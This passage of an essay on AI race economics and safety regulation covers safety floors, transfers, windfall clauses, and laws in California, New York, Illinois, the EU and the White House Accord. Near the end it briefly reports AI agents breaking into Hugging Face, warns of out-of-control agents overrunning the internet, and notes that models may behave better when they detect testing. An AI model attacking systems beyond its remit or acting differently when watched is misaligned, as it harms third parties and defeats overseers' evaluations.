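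With these resources, a floor of 6 leaves the poorer developer with only 1 unit for itself and cuts its score to 12. The richer developer's score rises to 132 because its rival now contributes half of the safety spending. A floor set at half of each developer's resources also lowers the poorer one's score, but only to 42.

The richer developer could compensate the poorer one and still gain from the floor. If it transferred 4 units under the floor of 6, it would score 84 and the poorer developer would score 60, both more than without any rule. The floor fixes their safety spending, so the transfer changes only what each keeps. A transfer that does nothing for safety by itself might therefore win a poorer developer's support for a floor.

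Faias and colleagues also describe transfers that, without a floor, help everyone. Suppose one developer has 20 units and four others have 8 each. Only the richest contributes, giving 10. If the other four each transfer 1 unit to it, it gives 12. Its score rises from 100 to 144, and theirs rise from 80 to 84. But if one of the four refused while the other three gave their units, it would score 92, so the four would need a binding agreement.

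Developers could also subsidise each other's safety work. In the original example with 12 units each, suppose each developer pays half of the other's safety costs. An extra unit of safety then costs the developer that buys it only half a unit, so total safety spending rises to 12 and both score 72, as they would under the floor. A transfer tied to safety spending can therefore achieve the same result as a floor, provided that each developer can check what the other counts as safety spending.

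Real developers may not meet the theorem's other conditions. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the result depends on contributors ignoring how their own choices affect relative prices, which a very large buyer of AI chips might not do. Barbieri and Malueg find that when contributors have private information about themselves, public spending can reduce private contributions by less than, exactly, or more than the amount spent. State-funded safety research could therefore raise total safety spending by less than its budget, or even reduce the total.

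### Moving capability between racing developers

In this example, the resources a developer keeps for itself harm nobody, but in a race the developer can use them to move faster, and its rival may respond by taking less care.

In the earlier race between developers with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, with full enmity, the front-runner's safety level equalled its lead, so the chance of success was 30 per cent. Moving 0.1 of capability from the front-runner to the runner-up would narrow the lead to 0.1 and cut the chance of success to 10 per cent. Moving the same amount the other way would widen the lead to 0.5 and raise the chance to 50 per cent.

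The runner-up might want to give its resources away. If it valued a rival's success at half of its own, the front-runner's safety level would start at 0.6 and the runner-up's expected payoff at 0.30. Giving up 0.1 of capability would let the front-runner take every precaution and raise the runner-up's expected payoff to 0.50. OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it.

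### Who should get cheaper computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, studies a government or chip supplier that can change what developers pay for computing power. Each developer divides its purchases between performance and safety. If it uses *X*ₚ on performance and *X*ₛ on safety, its performance *p* and the odds *s* that it avoids a disaster are

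*p* = *BX*ₚ^β and *s* = *AX*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ).

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at safety and at performance, and α and β describe how quickly each improves with more computing power. The exponent θ measures the trade-off between the two, and a larger θ means a more capable model is harder to make safe.

Suppose α and β are both one half and a model has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, or odds of 4 to 1. Its developer then uses four times as much computing power for both purposes. This doubles the odds if θ is zero, raising the chance to 89 per cent, but halves them if θ is 2, lowering it to 67 per cent. According to the paper, when developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Otherwise a higher price makes them less safe.

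Subsidising only one developer also changes how it competes with its rival. A small subsidy can reduce safety, but a very large one always increases it in the model, because the recipient gets so far ahead that it can stop worrying about its rival and spend on safety. This assumes the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that valued greater capability for its own sake might keep spending the subsidy on performance.

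The choice of recipient matters most when one developer is better at turning computing power into performance. If the trade-off between safety and performance is strong, helping the weaker developer brings the two closer together, and both cut corners. Helping the stronger one eases the pressure on it, so it can take more care, but if the trade-off is very strong, subsidising neither is safer still. If the trade-off is weak or absent, close rivals remain careful, so helping the weaker developer can increase safety, whereas widening the gap would push it to cut corners. This last result holds when any developer can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, helping the stronger developer is better unless greater performance makes safety much easier to achieve.

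Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more cautious developer often backfires. They first treat a developer as cautious if it believes safety is hard to achieve. When its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the cautious developer is better. When their beliefs are closer, helping either one could be better. They then treat a developer as cautious if it expects to lose more in a disaster. Under this definition, subsidising the *less* cautious developer is safer in many cases, because it takes more care once it feels less pressure, and its rival won't cut precautions much even if it falls behind.

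These findings come from a computer search over many combinations of parameter values, not from proofs. The main cases have two developers that can't leave the race. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models, though researchers could start to estimate it by measuring how much safety work successive models needed to pass the same outside test. Without such an estimate, a government that subsidised a second developer to create competition could not be sure it was making the race safer.

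A transfer that persuades a developer to stop competing avoids part of this problem. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager in which a front-runner shares technology with a rival in return for the rival leaving the race. The front-runner has reason to offer this deal if the two developers aren't too close in capability.

### More resources for everyone

A state subsidy can also give every developer more resources without changing their relative positions. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this always makes powerful AI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of developers. The effect reverses at the same critical number at which the expected value of winning the race changes sign.

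When there are few developers, extra resources may make the winning system safer, because developers can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Extra resources make the system more dangerous when there are many developers. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, told UChicago Harris that governments might therefore limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A safety floor doesn't require a government to choose which companies survive. A government that only restricted computing power in a market with few developers could take away resources that would have paid for safety work.

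### Giving away the prize in advance

Developers can also agree to transfer profits they haven't earned yet. Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, they promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. The proposal was mainly meant to spread the benefits of AI, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) finds that it could also make the race safer.

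They add the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Winning matters less when the winner has to give most of the prize away, and losing matters less when the money goes to something the loser also values. If the winner donates a share τ, and developers value a donated dollar as much as *v* dollars of their own profit, the clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τ(1 − *v*)).

If a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to each developer in the earlier race between capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a clause that gives away about 80 per cent of the prize reduces enmity from 1 to 0.3. Enmity then equals the front-runner's lead, so the front-runner takes every precaution. Its expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.68, even after the donation. The front-runner would gain from some such clause as long as it valued a donated dollar at 23 cents or more. If it were so far ahead that it already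 took every precaution, it would have no reason to sign.

Developers have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. If two developers with full enmity and a maximum capability of 1 expect to learn each other's capabilities later, each should be willing to pledge the entire prize if it values a donated dollar at 17 cents or more. In a safer race, with enmity of one half and a maximum capability of 2, each would need to value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more.

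Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that developers don't wait for others to sign. They also acknowledge that a company powerful enough to earn such profits might be powerful enough to break its promise. In the model, capabilities are fixed from the start, but a real developer has to raise billions of dollars to build them, and investors would be unlikely to provide the money if the developer had pledged all the profits to charity. The clause might still work if it applied only to profits above a very high threshold, but then it would not reduce competition for profits below that threshold.

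Developers could instead own shares in each other. If each received 40 per cent of the other's profits, the runner-up would gain less by overtaking, and the front-runner in this race could raise its safety level to 0.9. Competition authorities might object, because companies that share profits also have less reason to compete on price.

### Rewards and penalties

A reward for safe conduct is a transfer that depends on what the recipient does. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) compare rewards with penalties in an evolutionary model, in which developers tend to copy whichever approach has earned more. As in the laboratory race, unsafe work is faster but risks a setback in which the developer loses everything.

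These figures assume that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. If the chance of a setback is below 33 per cent, developers earn more on average when they all work unsafely. Above 78 per cent, safe conduct spreads without help. Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers would all earn more if they all worked safely, but unsafe conduct spreads because an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the prize.

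Safe developers can penalise an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it. They can reward a safe rival by speeding it up with staff or knowledge. Either action also slows the developer that takes it. In the intermediate range, penalties usually reduce unsafe conduct at least as much as rewards do, and they can work even if they slow the punisher as much as its target. A reward works only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver. Developers that give rewards also do worse than safe developers that accept them and give none, so rewarding tends to die out.

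When the risk is low, however, strong penalties can stop developers from taking risks that would have paid off, while rewards don't have this drawback. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the danger is clearly high. But a setback in their model harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also harmed rivals and the public, fewer risks would be worth taking and the argument against penalties would be weaker.

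A reward can also fail because the recipient uses it to develop AI faster. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a broker that arranges for developers to share computing power and data, and charges a fee that pays for safety research. Sharing speeds up the race, so the fee has to fund enough research to offset the added danger. The scheme reduces the danger only if that research contributes little to capabilities; otherwise, each additional deal increases it.

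### Whether equal rivals spend more for show

A transfer could also change how much developers spend to look safe. The closest theory is in *Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004), which studies consumers who buy a visible good partly to outrank others. In its model, everyone spends more on that good than is efficient. Almost everyone spends more on it in a richer society, and poorer people are worse off in a more equal one.

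The last result arises because equality puts people closer together. If ten people's visible purchases are $10 apart, spending an extra $10 moves someone up one place, but if the purchases are $2 apart, it moves her up five. People towards the bottom therefore have more reason to spend, and their rivals have more reason to respond. *Inequality, Status, and Consumption* reports five experiments that fit this explanation. When inequality was reduced, participants spent more if they were trying to gain rank, but less in cooperative settings.

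AI developers resemble these consumers when they compete for one contract that goes to whichever developer looks safest. In the earlier contest for a contract worth 8, a leader and a laggard together bought 2.67 units of visible safety. If a transfer of testing tools made the laggard's costs as low as the leader's, they would together buy 4 units. The laggard's net gain would rise from 0.89 to 2, and the leader's would fall from 3.56 to 2.

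The two-type signalling model only partly supports Hopkins and Kornienko's result. If visible safety becomes cheaper for the laggard, the leader has to buy more of it, but once their costs are equal, the signal stops working and neither has a reason to buy it. A gift of money has no effect in this model, because it changes neither the cost of visible safety nor the value of a good reputation. The result therefore applies to developers only if the transfer makes visible safety cheaper for the laggard and customers still reward whoever comes out ahead.

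It also matters whether customers care about rank or the size of the gap. In *Cardinal Sins?*, Ed Hopkins shows that when people compare amounts instead of ranks, greater inequality can *increase* visible spending and leave people at every income level worse off. Customers reward rank when they pick the top company in a safety ranking, and amount when they pay more for each percentage point of resistance to attack.

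### Who would prefer which instrument

In the race between developers with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the two would disagree about which arrangement is best. The table assumes that each values the other's success only for its share of the profits or the donations.

| Arrangement | Chance of success | Front-runner's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 of capability moves to the runner-up | 10% | 0.10 | 0 |
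| 0.1 of capability moves to the front-runner | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Each owns 40% of the other's profits | 90% | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Windfall clause of about 80% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Safety floor of 0.8 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

The front-runner prefers the floor, which makes its victory safe and lets it keep the whole prize. The runner-up prefers the windfall clause because the floor guarantees that it will lose and gives it nothing in return. The runner-up would also welcome a transfer large enough to put it in front, but the front-runner would never agree to one.

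The two developers would find it easier to agree before either knew who was ahead. With full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, a floor requiring complete safety would give each an expected payoff of 0.50. A clause donating the whole prize would give each 0.60 if a donated dollar were worth 60 cents to them, so both would choose the clause. Both would choose the floor if they valued a donated dollar at less than 50 cents.

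When the main concern is a shared hazard and there is no race, a developer's preference depends more on its wealth than on its position. A rich developer that already pays for most of the safety work should favour a uniform floor, and may be willing to compensate poorer rivals for accepting it. A poor developer that contributes nothing would prefer to stay exempt, and should ask for money or computing power if it can't. Any developer that is rewarded for looking safer than its rivals has reason to oppose transfers that make safety cheaper for those rivals, unless it fears their accidents more than it values looking safer.

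## Judging existing minimum rules and developers' support for them

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed minimum rules for AI developers, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Most of these rules specify what a developer must write down, report or let others check. Few set a level of safety that a model must meet, so a developer can support them all without accepting a floor on safety itself.

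### California's law and the two modelled on it

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

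A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to address ten subjects, such as how the developer sets danger thresholds and uses outside testers, but the developer decides what to promise on each. With every new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. It also sends confidential summaries to the state about the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

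Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Amendments had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A developer that would lose $5 million for each week of delay might save money by breaking its own framework and paying the fine, unless the breach also drove away customers.

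SB 53 does more to make developers' promises credible than to raise the level of safety. The Attorney General can penalise a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A developer that promises an outside test of every model now breaks the law if it skips one, which makes the promise more convincing. But the law also gives cautious developers a reason to promise only "appropriate" testing, because it's hard to prove that a company failed to do that. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could delete a promise to pause, like the one Anthropic withdrew from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and still comply.

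New York's legislature originally passed a bill closer to a safety floor. The June 2025 version of its RAISE Act would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties similar to California's. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

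Illinois adopted the same template in July 2026. Its SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says that developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, and that large developers must pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. No other American law requires such an audit.

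Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* explains that the Illinois auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass every year. The audit still makes ignoring a promise riskier than it is under California's law, where a breach could go unnoticed until an employee reported it.

### Rules for the people who check

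California signed two more laws on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a developer to have its models checked. SB 813 requires a state agency to start designating "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. These are outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and no developer has to hire one, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If someone sues over harm caused by a model, a court may consider an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

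An earlier draft would have done more to help leaders stand out from developers that met only the minimum. According to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the draft provided for minimum standards based on existing law and "advanced" standards for systems that substantially exceeded them. Under the final law, customers must work out whether one developer's audit was more demanding than another's.

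The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell audits of whether a developer's controls comply with state law. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), one early version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted version bans them only from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General. AB 1405 therefore sets a floor for auditors, and affects developers only through the quality of the audits they can buy.

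### The European Union comes closest to a safety floor

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires all providers of general-purpose models, whatever their revenue, to document their models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models adequately against theft.

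Unlike the American laws, the Act requires developers to *reduce* risks. The European Commission can judge whether a developer has done enough, order it to do more and, as a last resort, take the model off the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

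The Act doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter decide for themselves how much risk they will accept, explain why, and promise not to proceed with a model that exceeds that level. So the EU has a floor in the defined sense, but nobody can say how high it is until the Commission rejects a developer's precautions as inadequate.

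### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on dangerous behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

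According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company may choose its own. The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

In December the companies accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring the auditor is thus a month before the deadline for the standards it might check. The dates at least let outsiders see whether a company is late, but if each company sets its own standards, they could differ widely.

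Signing the accord is weak evidence of how careful a company is. Anthropic, which had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, and xAI, which had an F, both signed it. This is a pooling outcome, although the audits could still reveal a difference if companies published them in full. The audits might also make AI systems safer, although in Gan's model they would not slow the race.

The government's reviews of models before release are also voluntary. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials planned to show a later framework for this vetting only to selected companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook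 private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and customers can't tell what passing it means.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | Who checks | Is it a uniform safety floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, mostly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Attorney General | Only for disclosure and process |
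| New York RAISE Act | Similar developers | Similar duties | State officials | Only for disclosure and process |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar developers | Similar duties and a yearly audit | Outside auditor and state officials | Only for disclosure and process |
| California SB 813 | Verification organisations that seek designation | Expertise and independence | State agency | No |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Registration and independence | State agency | No, but a floor for auditors |
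| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, for the strictest duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | Yes, at an unsettled level |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Controls, an auditor and a board committee | Auditors the companies choose | No, because it is voluntary |

None of these rules sets an exact common standard. California's law even encourages developers to disclose more than it requires, and so does Illinois's, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes. None of them would help a leading developer that wants to spend less on visible safety.

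### What the developers said and did

Anthropic has supported more of these rules than its rivals have. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing penalties that applied before any harm had occurred, and then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing that without a legal duty, developers might disclose less to compete. That year it also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, although it said it would prefer a national standard.

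OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and said the federal government should set the rules. In August 2025 it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Reuters reported that by 9 September 2026 OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that large groups of out-of-control AI agents might overrun the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to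 pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also embed evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed.

Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Two weeks later he signed the accord and called it "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). These positions are compatible because the accord requires checks but sets no limit on speed.

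The companies also split over the EU's code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes state-by-state AI regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife donated in a personal capacity and were among its largest donors. Brockman later signed the White House Accord, which sets out voluntary controls, on behalf of OpenAI. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The New York Times reported that month that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

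### Testing the support against five motives

A developer might support a rule for any of five reasons, and they predict different choices.

| Motive | What the developer should want | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from racing | A rule that slows every serious competitor | Support for a rule that leaves close rivals free |
| Raising rivals' costs | A rule that is cheap for it and expensive for them | Support for a rule that costs it more than them |
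| Heading off stricter or differing state laws | A mild national rule that overrides the states | Support for a national minimum that states may exceed |
| Signalling by endorsement | Public credit for its support | Effort on behalf of the rule where no outsider can see it |
| Conviction | A rule that reduces danger, even at its own expense | Private lobbying to weaken the rule |

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence for any of these motives, because the company already did most of what the law requires. The law also required little new work from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had published their own frameworks, so it was a poor way to burden them. It does not slow anyone down either, so relief from racing explains the endorsement only in the narrow sense Anthropic gave, that rivals can no longer gain an edge by publishing less.

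Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may have worked as a signal, since no other major developer gave one. But Spence's condition requires that endorsing hurt a laggard more than a careful developer, and political hostility would harm both equally. The deterrent for a laggard would be the expense of complying with the law it had helped to pass, which is small for SB 53. By the same reasoning, support for the Illinois audit should be more informative than support for SB 53, and support for New York's original ban on unreasonably risky releases should be more informative still.

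From 2024 to 2026, OpenAI consistently preferred national rules to state ones, though its positions on whether to regulate at all look inconsistent. It may want to head off state laws, or it may sincerely believe that one competent national regulator would do better than fifty states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the state laws as a growing patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) stresses how closely all three follow one model. If the laws differ little, the expense of complying with several of them is a weaker reason to replace them, and a developer that still insists on replacing them may be more worried about future state laws. OpenAI could dispel that suspicion by backing a national minimum that lets states go further.

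OpenAI's 2026 proposal may also reflect a change of mind. The company's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and it had since paused some of its training. A developer whose own precautions have just failed has reason to fear a rival's failure, and also to expect legislation and try to shape it.

Google has mostly taken the same position as OpenAI. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Its support for the accord and voluntary government testing is consistent with preferring arrangements it can help design. Meta's political spending and refusal to sign the EU's code suggest that it wants as few binding rules as possible. This could reflect a laggard's self-interest or a sincere belief that the rules would do more harm than good.

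Musk's motives are harder to judge. He supported SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI, when OpenAI and Google opposed it. A year later xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code. These positions fit his long-standing warnings about AI, but he was also in a legal dispute with OpenAI and trying to catch up with it, so he might have wanted a strict law because it would burden a rival. xAI's F for safety suggests that any sincere concern he has hasn't had much effect on the company's own practices.

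A developer's support for a rule would be most telling if the rule bound it more than its rivals. Few positions developers have taken come close to this. Amodei has long argued for limits on exporting advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese developers without affecting Anthropic. He might be right that this makes the world safer, but a company that wanted to hamper its competitors would also argue for these limits.

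A better test would be a law that applies only above a level of danger that just one developer's models have reached. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had crossed the "critical" threshold in its own framework. If it had then supported a law requiring government permission to train models above that threshold, it would have accepted a restriction that its less advanced rivals did not yet face. Such support would mean less from a developer that expected never to build a model that dangerous.

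The promise to embed evaluators passes part of the test. Anthropic accepted the burden before it knew that any rival would, which is hard to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. An evaluator who works inside the company can notice problems that a visiting tester would miss, so a careless developer has more to fear from an embedded evaluator. The pledge would be a strong signal if the evaluators could publish without permission and the company could not dismiss them for what they wrote. The pledge stopped distinguishing Anthropic from OpenAI once OpenAI matched it, but it still distinguished both from developers that had not made it.

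Political donations show that a developer cares about the outcome, which a press release does not. But a large donation fits four of the five motives equally well, and Anthropic's gift could also serve as a signal because the company announced it. Letters to legislators and proposed amendments reveal more because they show which clauses a company wanted to weaken. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and its total spending, but the company doesn't have to disclose which side it took. A law requiring companies to disclose their proposed amendments would make these motives much easier to judge.

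### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest companies, gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said were harming start-ups. According to Baker Botts, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that form an anti-competitive "moat".

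Amodei replied within days that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no commercial sense. The law does exempt these smaller companies from most of its duties. The lack of wider support among large developers also weakens Sacks's charge. If SB 53 protected every established developer, one would expect more than one of them to have endorsed it.

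The reply is weaker for a company that has just crossed the threshold. Suppose following the law costs every developer $5 million a year. This is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. Annual audits probably have a large fixed cost. A rule could reduce the problem by basing the scope of the audit on what a model can do, so that a small developer with a less capable model pays for a shorter audit.

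Companies are also more likely to capture the writing of technical standards than the passing of a law, because fewer outsiders pay attention. SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The accord's signatories will meet regularly to set standards themselves. These companies know more about the technology than most officials do, and a standard written without them might be useless. But they could also write one that matches their own procedures and forces a newcomer with an equally safe method to switch to theirs. Publishing the drafts and letting smaller developers object would make this harder, which is one reason to worry about a federal framework that only selected companies can read.

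Denicolò's model suggests another way early safety spending can shape the law without improper influence. The opening findings of SB 53 cite the major developers' voluntary adoption of safety frameworks as a reason to require them of every large developer. The legislature inferred that other developers could do what the leaders were already doing. This inference was fairly safe for an inexpensive document, but would be riskier for a test that only the richest developers could afford.

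### Adler's case for raising the floor

Anthropic hopes that a "race to the top" will lead developers to copy each other's best practices. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* that this isn't enough, because competition may improve the most careful companies but nothing makes the others follow. If any developer could cause a catastrophe, the public's safety depends on the least careful one. Adler therefore wants to raise the minimum standard for every developer.

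Suppose, for example, that four developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 10 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 13.5 per cent. If one of the four safer developers halves its own risk, this chance falls to 13.1 per cent. If a floor cuts the fifth developer's risk to 2 per cent instead, it falls to 5.9 per cent.

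The history of safety frameworks partly supports Adler. Other companies copied the first one, which Anthropic published in September 2023, so competition or example had some effect. California made frameworks compulsory for large developers 28 months after Anthropic published its own. Leading companies seem to be useful for discovering what can be done, and legislators for extending it to companies that would not have copied it. However, only the duty to have a framework spread and became law. The promise to pause, which was the more expensive part of Anthropic's original policy, didn't become law, and even Anthropic gave it up.

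Adler's argument also depends on the floor being high enough to change what the least careful developer does. The American state laws would require such a developer to describe its precautions, which might shame it into improving them. Only the EU could currently order improvements. The floor must also apply to that developer, which is far from guaranteed.

### Developers that the rules miss

Thresholds based on revenue and computing power exempt small companies, whose models could still be dangerous. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that another law may then be needed. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

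Efficient training can also keep a capable model below the thresholds. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers in use at any one time) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, although V3 performed about as well as leading Western models of the time. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as having systemic risk, but California would need new legislation to cover such a model.

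SB 53 covers developers that meet its thresholds and release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. But it doesn't treat someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards as a frontier developer, because that person has used very little computing power of their own. The original developer can't withdraw the downloaded copies either. A useful floor for open-weight models would therefore have to apply before release, for example by requiring developers to test how dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards. This would cost open-weight developers more than closed ones, so closed developers' support for it could come from conviction, a wish to burden rivals, or both.

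The laws can apply to foreign developers, but they may be hard to enforce. Illinois's law applies even if only part of a developer's activity takes place in the state, and the EU's Act covers any provider that puts a model on the European market. A foreign company with European customers has revenue at stake, but one that only posts its model's weights online may have no office or revenue that a court can reach. If American developers accepted burdensome limits and such a company did not, they would be like the team that commits to caution while its rival remains free. This matters much less for a duty to publish a framework than for a limit on capability research.

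### Passing the check without being safe

A developer covered by the rules might comply only on paper. It can choose a lenient auditor, because the Illinois law and the accord both have the company hire its own. SB 813 bans designated organisations from accepting a fee that depends on the result of an assessment, but it lets the company they assess pay them, so an auditor that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

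An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories responded by polluting less. AI risks are harder to measure than pollution, so a lenient AI auditor would be harder to catch. Legislators could copy the common fund and the random assignment without knowing much about AI.

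Testers sometimes depend on developers for resources as well as fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but a tester with less of a reputation to protect might have been more accommodating.

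Developers can also keep their riskiest work out of public view. SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish a report on a powerful model it uses only for its own research, only to give the state confidential summaries. The public therefore misses much of what matters in a race, because an unreleased model can speed up work on its successors. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars once reduced their emissions only in the laboratory. Auditors are more likely to notice this if they can read records of the model's ordinary use.

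### Agreements that antitrust law may forbid

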